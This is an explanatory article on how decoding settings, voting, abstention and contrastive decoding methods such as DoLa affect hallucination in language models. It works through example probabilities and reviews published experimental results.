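# How decoding, citation, self-revision and abstention affect hallucination in language models

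## What is a hallucination, and where in generation can one intervene?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models and answer questions by predicting what an answer would look like. The predictions are often right, but wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as correct ones. A chatbot may give an invented birthday, a quotation nobody wrote, or a summary containing a figure that isn't in the document. Researchers call such statements hallucinations.

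Some remedies add knowledge, for instance by training a larger model on more text. Others leave the model's knowledge unchanged and alter how it produces an answer. A developer can change how the model picks each word, make it cite sources, have it revise its draft, or let it decline to answer. How much any of these helps depends on what caused the error, and understanding that requires looking at how a model generates text.

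### One token at a time

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, a raw score that is higher the better the token fits as the next one. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

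Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1.

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the vocabulary holds only three tokens: Canberra with a logit of 2, Sydney with 1 and Melbourne with 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, so it always writes Canberra. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it names a wrong city about a third of the time. The program appends the chosen token to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model, and repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

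The probability of a whole answer $w_1, \dots, w_T$ to a question $q$ is therefore a product with one factor per token:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid q, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The survey *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "decoding" to mean the procedures that turn these probabilities into text. Many systems sample from the probabilities, and settings such as temperature and top-p make the choice of each token more or less random.

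The logit measures how well a token continues the text, which correlates with truth only to the extent that training made it so. No step in this loop checks whether a token is true. The loop also can't remove a token once it is chosen. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a wrong opening affects what follows.

### False, or unsupported by the source

The word hallucination has had two meanings, and a sentence can meet either one without meeting the other. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers used it for anything in a summary that the document does not support, even if it is true. When people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the term came to include false claims about the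 world.

In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a supplied text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998. The answer is true but contradicts the source. If the model had answered 2001, it would have been faithful to the source but wrong about the world. Which answer is better depends on whether the user asked for a summary of the text or for facts about Google.

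Liu and colleagues conclude that any test of hallucination must specify in advance what counts as true, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and they count only the false ones as hallucinations. Summarisation researchers use the term more broadly, to include claims that the document neither supports nor contradicts.

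*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses another standard, which is whether the output is consistent with the model's own training data. In its example, a model with training data up to September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held, and it answers Tokyo instead of Paris. *HalluLens* counts this as a factual error but not a hallucination, because the answer is consistent with the training data. A claim that a method "cuts hallucinations by 40%" means little unless one knows which of these standards was used.

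### Why a model gets a fact wrong

A false answer about the world can have at least three causes. The model may lack the fact. It may rank a wrong token highest even though it could produce the right answer under other conditions. Or it may rank the right token highest, but random sampling picks a different one, as with Sydney above. A single wrong answer looks the same in all three cases, so researchers tell them apart by asking the model again in different ways.

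Repeating the same question reveals errors from random sampling. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time; the best model scored 92.4%. Sampling seems to cause few of the errors in short factual answers. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and collected six answers to each question, one greedy and five sampled with moderate randomness. On about 95% of the questions, the six answers were all right or all wrong. Sampling could well cause a larger share of the errors in long answers, which involve many more random draws.

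Missing knowledge and failed recall are harder to tell apart. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and let it continue, or asked for the fact with that text in view. To test whether it could recall the fact, they removed the text and asked four questions, two in each direction, such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them when they answered immediately, and 11–12% even when they wrote out their reasoning first.

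The size of that gap depends partly on how Calderon and colleagues defined storage and recall. They counted a fact as stored if the model succeeded once on either storage task, but recall required mostly correct answers to all four questions, so a fact that a model can give forwards but not backwards counts as a failure of recall. Wikipedia is also the kind of text that developers are most likely to train on. Missing facts remain common for obscure material and for small models. The smallest model tested, with 1 billion parameters, failed to store 85% of the facts.

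Some failures of recall happen at the first token. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) had 16 open models answer questions with greedy decoding, so random sampling could not have caused the errors. They then gave each model the first token of the correct answer and let it continue. Among answers at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Giving a random first token instead lowered accuracy.

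Supplying the right token reveals part of the answer, so a corrected error doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct openings with wrong ones of the same type and prior probability, and found that models continued the correct ones with more confidence. In practice, nobody knows the right token in advance. When they searched over possible openings without knowing the answer, they gained little because the models still ranked their own wrong opening higher.

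### Where the four interventions act

**Choosing tokens** happens at each step of generation, after the model computes the logits and before a token is added to the text. Making the choice less random can prevent sampling errors. A better rule might also correct some failures of recall if the right token already ranks near the top. In the experiment by Sok and colleagues, the cue corrected about two-thirds of the errors in which the right token had ranked second to fifth, but under a third of those in which it had ranked below the top thousand. No rule for choosing tokens can recover the difference between Canberra and Sydney if the model's computations don't contain it.

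**Citing** usually begins before the model generates its first token. The system retrieves passages and adds them to the input, which changes the logits. The passages can supply facts the model lacks. The second meaning of hallucination then also applies, because the source may not support the statement. A model that cites from memory has no retrieved passage to draw on and may invent the reference.

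**Revising** starts once a draft exists. The model receives the question and its draft, then runs the same loop again. In intrinsic self-correction, it gets no outside evidence or feedback, so the second pass can use only the stored facts. That pass may recover a fact the first one missed, or replace a right answer with a wrong one.

**Declining**, or abstention, replaces an answer with "I don't know", so it can remove a wrong answer but not correct it. It works on errors from any source, as long as there is a way to tell which answers are likely to be wrong.

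Developers can also train a model to cite, revise or decline unprompted, in which case the behaviour comes out of the ordinary token loop.

Some direct evidence indicates that how well an intervention works depends on the source of the error. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sorted the wrong answers of two mid-sized models into recoverable errors, where some rewording, change of instruction or decoding setting brought out the correct answer, and persistent errors, where none did. They then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The seven that rely on signs of uncertainty corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they flagged, and about 4% of the persistent ones. Only methods that bring in outside knowledge did clearly better on persistent errors, correcting about 20%. Simhi and colleagues found a similar difference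 when they shifted a model's internal activations towards truthful answers. This corrected 13–21% of errors on questions the model could otherwise answer, compared with 5–7% on questions it had got wrong all six times.

Neither method sorts errors cleanly. Kim and colleagues counted an error as "recoverable" if the model answered correctly even once under any condition, so a lucky guess counts as knowledge, and the category combines unlucky sampling with failed recall. Further rewordings of the question could also produce correct answers for some of the errors classed as persistent.

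Their data also show that allowing models to decline mainly reduces persistent confident errors. When they added an instruction that allowed "I don't know", these errors fell from 36% to 4% of the questions the models had got wrong, and expressions of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The share of recoverable errors hardly changed. A question was labelled uncertain if the model admitted doubt even once, under any wording, so in ordinary use the models would decline less often than the 32% figure suggests.

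### Counting the answers a model does not give

A system that can decline to answer needs at least two measures. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines the other 20, its coverage is 80/100, or 80%, and its selective risk is 20/80, or 25%. The two usually move together. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) notes that rejecting more cases can lower the risk but also lowers coverage.

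If the same system had at first answered everything, with 60 right and 40 wrong, it would have halved its wrong answers without learning any new facts. Declining by coin toss would also have reduced them, as the third row of the table shows. The last two rows show real results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports these results, and coverage and selective risk are calculated from them.

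| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 40% |
| Declines 20 it would have got wrong | 60 | 20 | 20 | 80% | 25% |
| Declines 20 at random | 48 | 32 | 20 | 80% | 40% |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 99% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 48% | 54% |

The newer model gave 49 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and slightly fewer right ones. If o4-mini had answered a random 48 of every hundred questions, it would have given about 36 wrong answers and 12 right ones. So answering fewer questions would by itself account for most of the drop in wrong answers. The rest of the drop, along with the roughly ten right answers that abstaining at random would have lost, reflects better selection of which questions to answer, or perhaps some difference in the two models' knowledge.

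Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that training and grading reward guessing. They had four frontier models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline to answer whenever the two answers disagreed. With their knowledge unchanged, all four models made fewer errors and gave fewer right answers.

Published rates also need care because they use different denominators. Kim and colleagues asked 24 researchers who had written papers on hallucination whether confident errors should be separated from expressed uncertainty; 23 said yes, but only four said they had done so in their own work. The testing firm Artificial Analysis computes its hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all questions a model did not get right, which would be 50% for the system with 60 right, 20 wrong and 20 declined. On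 one version of the firm's leaderboard, *All evaluations*, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. It has about a billion parameters and declined nearly everything it could not answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%.

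## Does less random sampling make answers more accurate?

In the Canberra example, sampling produced a wrong city about a third of the time, and greedy decoding removed that error. Many developers therefore reduce the randomness when they want accurate answers. Doing so only helps if the model ranks the right answer first.

### Temperature, top-p and greedy decoding

Temperature is a number $T$ that divides every logit before the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

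$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the logits, so the top token gains probability, and a higher one narrows them, but the order of the tokens stays the same. Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne have probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they have 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and at 2 they have 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%.

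As $T$ approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1. Dividing by exactly 0 is impossible, so software treats a temperature of 0 as an instruction to decode greedily:

$$w_t = \arg\max_i \, p_i$$

Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, removes unlikely tokens instead. The program goes down the list from the most probable token and stops as soon as the probabilities add up to a threshold $p$. It then samples only from this set $S$, after rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again:

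$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j} \;\text{ if } i \in S, \qquad q_i = 0 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

With a threshold of 0.9, top-p sampling keeps Canberra and Sydney, which together reach 91.0%, and removes Melbourne, so Canberra's probability rises to 73.1%. With a threshold of 0.6, it keeps only Canberra and gives the same result as greedy decoding.

### When the most probable answer is wrong

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6 and the right answer 0.4. Greedy decoding is then wrong every time, while sampling at temperature 1 is right 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares both probabilities before rescaling them, which reduces the right answer's probability to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 31%.

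If the right answer has a probability of 0.6 and the wrong answer 0.4, greedy decoding is always right and sampling is right 60% of the time. Over a whole test, the accuracy of greedy decoding is the share of questions on which the right answer ranks first, while the accuracy of sampling is roughly the average probability of the right answer. On a 100-question test where the right answer has a probability of 0.6 on 70 questions and 0.4 on the other 30, greedy decoding gets 70 right and sampling gets about 54.

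Greedy decoding was clearly more accurate than random sampling in *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), which tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions. The questions covered hard-to-guess facts, such as who someone's spouse is or which company made a product. Greedy decoding was right on 21.2% of them, compared with 13.3% for a random pick from 1,000 answers sampled at a temperature of 1.

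Temperature affects newer models much less. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four recent open models on 1,094 knowledge questions at temperatures of 0 and 1, and the share of questions with complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) also found that hallucination rates were largely stable across temperatures. One possible reason is that many newer models write out their reasoning before answering, and different chains of reasoning can end in the same answer.

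*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) reports a far larger effect. Accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose, and small Llama models lost over 60% of their accuracy in some cases. But the experiment included only questions that each model had already answered correctly, so extra randomness could only lower accuracy. The result shows how fragile right answers are, but it is weak evidence about overall accuracy.

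### Factual-nucleus sampling

Greedy decoding tends to make longer texts repetitive. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) looked for a compromise between greedy decoding and random sampling. They suspected that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than at its start. A model can begin with "Samuel Witwer's father is" without stating anything false, but few continuations are true. Their model continued with an invented detail, "a Lutheran minister".

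Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, is top-p sampling with a threshold that shrinks as the sentence goes on. For the $t$-th token of a sentence, the threshold is

$$p_t = \max\{\omega, \; p \times \lambda^{t-1}\}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how fast it shrinks and $\omega$ is a floor. Take $p = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\omega = 0.3$. The threshold is 0.9 for the first token, 0.81 for the second and 0.59 for the fifth, and it stays at 0.3 from the twelfth token on. After a full stop it returns to 0.9. Without this reset, the pool of allowed tokens would stay small for the rest of a long text. Without the floor, a long sentence would end in what amounts to greedy decoding.

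Lee and colleagues had a 1.3-billion-parameter model continue true sentences about topics that have Wikipedia articles. They counted a name, date or similar item as an error if the relevant article did not contain it, so a true detail missing from the article would also count as an error.

| Decoding rule | Names and dates missing from the article | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p, threshold 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.2% |
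| Factual-nucleus | 42.1% | 7.1% |
| Greedy | 39.9% | 33.1% |

Factual-nucleus sampling got most of the accuracy of greedy decoding with about a fifth of the repetition. Lee and colleagues also tried fixed thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, since a lower threshold reduces errors too. Factual-nucleus sampling still made fewer errors than fixed thresholds at the same level of variety. Some of the advantage of less random decoding may come from how errors are measured, since a text that keeps repeating the names in its opening sentence adds few new ones that could be wrong.

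These results are now mostly of historical interest because the models weren't trained to follow instructions or answer questions. Even the best decoding rule in the table left about 40% of the names unsupported. Model size affected the error rate more than the decoding rule did. A model with 530 billion parameters had an error rate of 33.3% with top-p sampling and 20.9% with greedy decoding. Some of the errors that remained under greedy decoding were mix-ups between similar people. For example, the largest model credited the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of its actual author, Nicholas Sparks. The two write similar kinds of fiction, and the model ranked the wrong one first.

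### Temperature when the answer is in a document

The largest test of temperature used questions about supplied documents. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) ran 35 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs at each setting. The inputs were up to about 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens long, and the study processed 172 billion tokens in total.

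Roig used templates to generate documents from a database of invented facts, so a program could grade every answer without a human or another model as judge. Some questions asked for a fact from one document, and others required combining facts from several. A third group asked about people, things or details that did not appear in the documents. Roig calls a specific answer to one of these questions a fabrication.

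Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 (60%) of 90 combinations of model, input length and hardware. But a higher temperature gave the least fabrication in 48 (53%) of them, and Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models.

The second result is weaker than it sounds, because it compares the best of three higher temperatures with a single lower one. If temperature made no difference, one of the three higher settings would have the lowest fabrication rate about 75% of the time by chance. If fabrication rose steadily with temperature in half the models and fell steadily in the other half, one of them would have the lowest rate 50% of the time. A figure of 53% therefore gives no reason to expect a higher temperature to reduce fabrication.

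The differences between temperatures were also small. On the shortest inputs, the median gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 percentage points, while the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart. Some of the differences between temperatures are probably noise, because one model's fabrication rate at temperature 0 was 24.0% on one server and 21.6% on another with the same hardware. Even with each model at its best temperature, fabrication on the shortest inputs ranged from 1.2% for GLM 4.5 to 78% for a small Granite model.

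Temperature had a much clearer effect on endless loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. Loops were rare on short inputs, but on inputs of 128,000 tokens Llama 3.1 8B hit the limit on 14.05% of questions at temperature 0 and 2.05% at temperature 1. For GLM 4.7 on inputs of 200,000 tokens, the rate fell from 2.59% to 0.05%. According to Roig, once a repeated phrase becomes its own most probable continuation, greedy decoding keeps repeating it, but a random draw can break the loop. Lee and colleagues had measured the same weakness four years earlier. Roig counted every answer that hit the limit as a loop, so a few may have been coherent but very long.

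Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software. The study's documents are synthetic, and text written from templates may be easier or harder to search than real contracts and reports. The study also leaves out the proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These problems matter less for the comparison between temperatures than for the absolute rates, because each model was tested on the same kinds of documents at every temperature.

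### Voting over several samples

Another approach keeps the randomness and tries to average it out. In self-consistency, a program asks a model the same question $N$ times at a temperature above 0 and returns the most common answer:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$$

The $i$-th term in the sum is 1 if the $i$-th sample gave the answer $y$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for $y$. The method became popular because of its results in arithmetic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the original figures for Google's PaLM-540B, whose score on a set of school maths problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4% with 40 samples.

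Voting works when the wrong answers differ from one another. A right answer with a probability of only 30% will win a large vote if seven wrong answers have 10% each, but will lose if a single wrong answer has 40%. In the example where the wrong answer has a probability of 0.6 and the right answer 0.4, a vote over 15 samples cuts the right answer's chance from 40% to 21%, and a larger vote pushes it towards zero. If the probabilities are swapped, a 15-sample vote raises the right answer's chance from 60% to 79%.

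A vote over many sampled answers selects the model's most probable answer. For a one-word answer, greedy decoding finds the same answer in a single run. Voting helps more in arithmetic because many chains of reasoning can lead to the same result, and the vote adds them up, while greedy decoding follows only one.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) gives an example of an error that majority voting would not correct. When asked 30 times which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B answered "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct answer, "Blaenavon", once.

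Errors that a model repeats across samples seem to persist as models grow. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 samples for each question that a model had got wrong with greedy decoding. In larger models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer, but errors shared by all 15 samples were about as common or slightly more common. For small models on hard science questions, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that a vote over 64 samples lowered expected accuracy on most of the problems.

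Reasoning also makes errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing their parameters. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model on one set of maths problems. It rose in all ten comparisons across maths and multiple-choice tests. Reasoning also left fewer problems on which the model was mostly wrong. On that set of maths problems, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and voting corrected about a quarter of the remaining errors in either mode.

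Voting adds few right answers on factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) compared a single sample with a vote over 15 samples for five models without access to outside sources. On SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved the most, by about 4 percentage points. GPT-5-mini gained about 1 point, and o3-mini did not improve.

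Voting did make wrong answers less common, by about 8 points for GPT-5-mini and 5 for o3-mini. But most of the wrong answers that disappeared turned into "I don't know" (on SimpleQA, 74% of them with GPT-5-mini, 80% with o3-mini and 97% with Qwen3-8B). Refusals probably won so often because they all count as the same answer, while wrong guesses split the vote. In these tests voting worked mainly as a form of abstention, with disagreement between samples as the sign of doubt, and it lowered the error rate largely by answering fewer questions.

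### How many errors the settings can reach

In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, a single random sample answered about 13 of every 100 questions correctly. Greedy decoding, which removes the randomness, answered about 21 correctly, a gain of about 8. A vote over all 1,000 samples answered less than one more per 100 correctly than greedy decoding did.

On another 22 questions, the right answer came up at least once among the 1,000 samples but lost the vote. Some of these right answers must be lucky guesses, since a model that names enough plausible people will sometimes name the right one. *SSRL* (2025) found a similar gap on easier questions. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters produced the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries for 81.2% of the questions in the TriviaQA trivia test, but voting brought only marginal gains on average across six question sets.

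On the remaining 56 questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) makes the general point that a lower temperature can't prevent errors that come from missing, outdated or wrong associations in the model. The shares would be better for larger models and better-known facts, but the same limit would apply. Temperature and top-p never move one token above another, so when the wrong token ranks first, only a rule that changes the ranking can correct the error.

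## How does contrasting two predictions favour factual words?

Contrastive decoding can change which token ranks first. At each step, the program obtains two predictions for the next token, a stronger one and a deliberately weaker one, and subtracts the weaker prediction's scores from the stronger one's. This raises tokens that only the stronger prediction favours relative to tokens that both favour. If the predictions differ mainly in how much factual knowledge they reflect, the subtraction favours factual words. But they can also differ in other ways, such as how well they follow instructions, and the subtraction amplifies those differences too.

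### A large model and a small one

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, proposed the method to keep long texts fluent and on topic. They paired a large model with a small one from the same family, such as OPT-13B, with 13 billion parameters, and OPT-125M, with 125 million. Small models repeat themselves and lose the thread more often, so a token that the small model strongly prefers is suspect. The score of a token $w$ is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

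$$s(w) = \log p_{\text{large}}(w) - \log p_{\text{small}}(w)$$

Subtracting the small model's log probabilities from the large model's can give implausible tokens high scores. In one example from Li and colleagues, the large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ and the small model gave it $8 \times 10^{-14}$. Both are practically zero, but the first is about 37,500 times the second, so "NetMessage" got the highest score. The method can also give low scores to obviously correct tokens. After "unic", the first piece of "unicorn", both models gave the correct ending a probability of about 99%, so the difference was close to zero and worse continuations scored higher.

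The plausibility constraint prevents both mistakes. It bars every token whose probability under the large model is below a set fraction of the top token's probability. With the fraction of 0.1 that Li and colleagues used, the allowed set is

$$\mathcal{V} = \{\, w : p_{\text{large}}(w) \ge 0.1 \times \max_{v} p_{\text{large}}(v) \,\}$$

"NetMessage" falls far below this threshold. After "unic", the correct ending has a probability of 99%. No other token reaches a tenth of that, so the correct ending is the only candidate left.

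Human raters chose the resulting texts as more coherent 2.6 times as often as they chose texts from top-p sampling. Li and colleagues tested fluency and coherence, but not whether the statements were true.

### DoLa: an earlier layer as the weaker prediction

DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, takes both predictions from one model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers (32 in LLaMA-7B), each of which updates a long list of numbers. Normally only the last layer's list goes through the output step that produces the logits. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, suspected that the later layers add factual knowledge, so that an earlier layer could serve as the less informed prediction. For each new token, the program does the following:

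1. It applies the output step to a set of earlier layers as well. Each early layer $j$ then has its own probability $q_j(w)$ for every token, alongside the last layer's $q_N(w)$.
2. It picks the early layer $M$ whose prediction differs most from the last layer's.
3. It subtracts the log-probabilities, so each token's score is $\log q_N(w) - \log q_M(w)$.
4. It applies the plausibility constraint, using the last layer's probabilities, and turns the remaining scores into probabilities with the softmax function.

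The measure of difference in the second step is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares each prediction with the average of the two, $m(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(q_N(w) + q_j(w))$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(q_N, q_j) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w q_N(w)\log\frac{q_N(w)}{m(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w q_j(w)\log\frac{q_j(w)}{m(w)}$$

The result is 0 when the two predictions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Washington State. Chuang and colleagues use this example, but the numbers here are invented.

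| Token | Early layer | Last layer | Last divided by early | Score (log of the ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.125 | 0.12 |
| Olympia | 0.02 | 0.40 | 20 | 3.00 |
| A stray token | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 100 | 4.61 |

Greedy decoding would choose Seattle. After the subtraction, Olympia scores well above Seattle, but the stray token scores above both. The constraint then removes the stray token, whose probability is below the threshold of 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045. A softmax over the two cities gives Olympia a probability of about 95%.

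The same threshold means that DoLa can correct an error only if the last layer already gives the right word a high enough probability. If the last layer had given Olympia 0.04 instead of 0.40, the constraint would have excluded it too.

The subtraction also favours any token whose probability grows from layer to layer, whatever the cause. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) points out that this growth may occur because the model has retrieved a fact, is following an instruction, or is becoming more confident in a mistake. If Seattle had risen from 0.02 to 0.45 and Olympia had stayed at 0.40, DoLa would have made Seattle, the wrong answer, more likely.

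Chuang and colleagues found some evidence that facts appear in the later layers. They ran LLaMA-7B on a set of annotated sentences and recorded which layer's prediction differed most from the last layer's. For ordinary words, it was the input layer 76% of the time. For names, it was the input layer 36% of the time, and a layer in the upper half of the stack more than half the time. The model's predictions for names were apparently still changing shortly before the last layer.

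### What DoLa's gains consisted of

The main results come from the first LLaMA models, released in 2023, and are now mostly of historical interest, but the way refusals affected them still matters. The test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as how long one must wait before reporting a missing person. A version of GPT-3 trained as a grader scored each answer for truth and informativeness. The prompt allowed the answer "I have no comment", which counts as truthful but uninformative.

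The table gives percentages of all questions, with ordinary greedy decoding before the arrow and DoLa after it.

| LLaMA model | Truthful | Truthful and informative | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.4 → 42.1 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
| 13B | 38.8 → 48.8 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 6.7 → 2.1 |
| 33B | 62.5 → 56.4 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 38.1 → 8.2 |
| 65B | 50.2 → 54.3 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 19.1 → 4.8 |

The headline gain of 12 to 17 points, shown in the middle column, was largest for the 33B model, the only one whose answers became less truthful. Per hundred questions, that model gave about 17 more answers that were both true and informative, about 6 more that were false, and about 23 fewer that were true but uninformative. For the question "What are the effects of red shoes?", ordinary decoding produced "I have no comment", while DoLa produced the claim that red shoes make it harder to hide.

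This was still an improvement if one counts only informative answers as answers, since coverage rose from about 69% to 93% and selective risk fell from about 54% to 47%. But a reader of all the output would have seen more false statements than before. Huang cites the same result as a reason to report truth and informativeness separately.

The smaller models rarely refused to answer to begin with, so most of their gain came from giving fewer false answers. For the 7B model, false answers fell from 69.6% to 57.9%. For the 65B model, they fell by only 4 points, and the rest of its 14-point gain came from fewer empty answers.

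Contrasting two models instead increased refusals. With LLaMA-7B as the weaker model, LLaMA-33B's responses were truthful for 81.5% of the questions, but it refused to answer 62.7% of the questions. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better at following the instruction about "I have no comment", so the subtraction boosted that phrase. If so, the contrast amplified a difference in instruction-following rather than in factual knowledge.

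The combined score for this method is also too generous. The published figure of 36.7% equals the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones (81.5% × 45.0%). The same is true at the other two sizes tested, but not for DoLa or ordinary decoding. Multiplying the shares assumes that truthful answers are as likely to be informative as any others, which can't be true when so many truthful answers are refusals. The share of answers that are both truthful and informative could be as low as 26.5%, below the 31.7% for ordinary decoding.

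DoLa's gains on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA depend on how answers are scored. MC2 is the share of probability that a model gives to the true options. For LLaMA-7B, it rose from 40.6 to 63.8 when Chuang and colleagues left out the final softmax, but only to 52.2 when they kept it, so half of the gain came from leaving it out. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model ranks the best true option above every false one. It rose by 6.6 points for the 7B model and changed by about a point or less for the three larger models.

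On other tests the gains were smaller. DoLa raised accuracy by 0.2 to 3.7 points on FACTOR, where a model must pick the true continuation of a passage, and by 1 to 4 points on StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning. But it lowered the accuracy of GPT-2 Medium, which has 335 million parameters, from 41.0% to 22.2% on the news part of FACTOR. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the layers of such a small model don't differ enough in the knowledge they contain.

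### When the early layer is almost empty

DoLa did little to improve factual recall in a newer model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested it in *DeCoRe*, using either the lower or the upper half of the layers as candidates. The share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative fell from 44.6% to 43.7% with the lower half and 43.5% with the upper half, and refusals rose by about a point. TriviaQA accuracy stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary decoding.

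*PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result on TruthfulQA with the closely related Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Informative answers rose from 42.0% to 66.5%, and false answers nearly doubled, from 11.1% to 20.9%. This resembles the older result for LLaMA-33B. On TriviaQA, though, accuracy again barely changed, from 67.0% to 67.3%.

Yu and colleagues then looked at the early predictions themselves, using 1,000 TriviaQA questions. They measured entropy, which is low when a prediction concentrates on a few tokens and high when it spreads its probability evenly:

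$$H(q) = -\sum_w q(w)\log q(w)$$

The full model's predictions had an average entropy of 1.37. The early-layer predictions that DoLa used averaged 11.75, and an even spread over Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would have 11.76, so the early layer gave every token nearly the same probability. On average, fewer than one of the early layer's top 25 tokens was also in the full model's top 25.

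Subtracting such a prediction does almost nothing. If the early layer gives each of $V$ tokens the probability $1/V$, the score becomes

$$\log q_N(w) - \log \frac{1}{V} = \log q_N(w) + \log V$$

If the earlier layer has no useful prediction yet, the contrast raises every token's score by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. DoLa's selection rule makes this more likely because it picks the layer that differs most from the last one, and a layer with no useful prediction differs a great deal. Yu and colleagues found that the rule often picked the earliest layer available. This finding fits the flat TriviaQA scores but doesn't explain the large shifts on TruthfulQA. Other researchers have since tested whether the contrast causes such gains at all.

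PruneCD, the alternative that Yu and colleagues propose, gets its weaker prediction by skipping some of the model's middle layers. To choose which layers to skip, they removed one layer at a time and listed those whose removal lowered TruthfulQA scores most. The weakened model remained informative, with an entropy of 2.27 and an average of 15.5 of its top 25 tokens matching the full model's.

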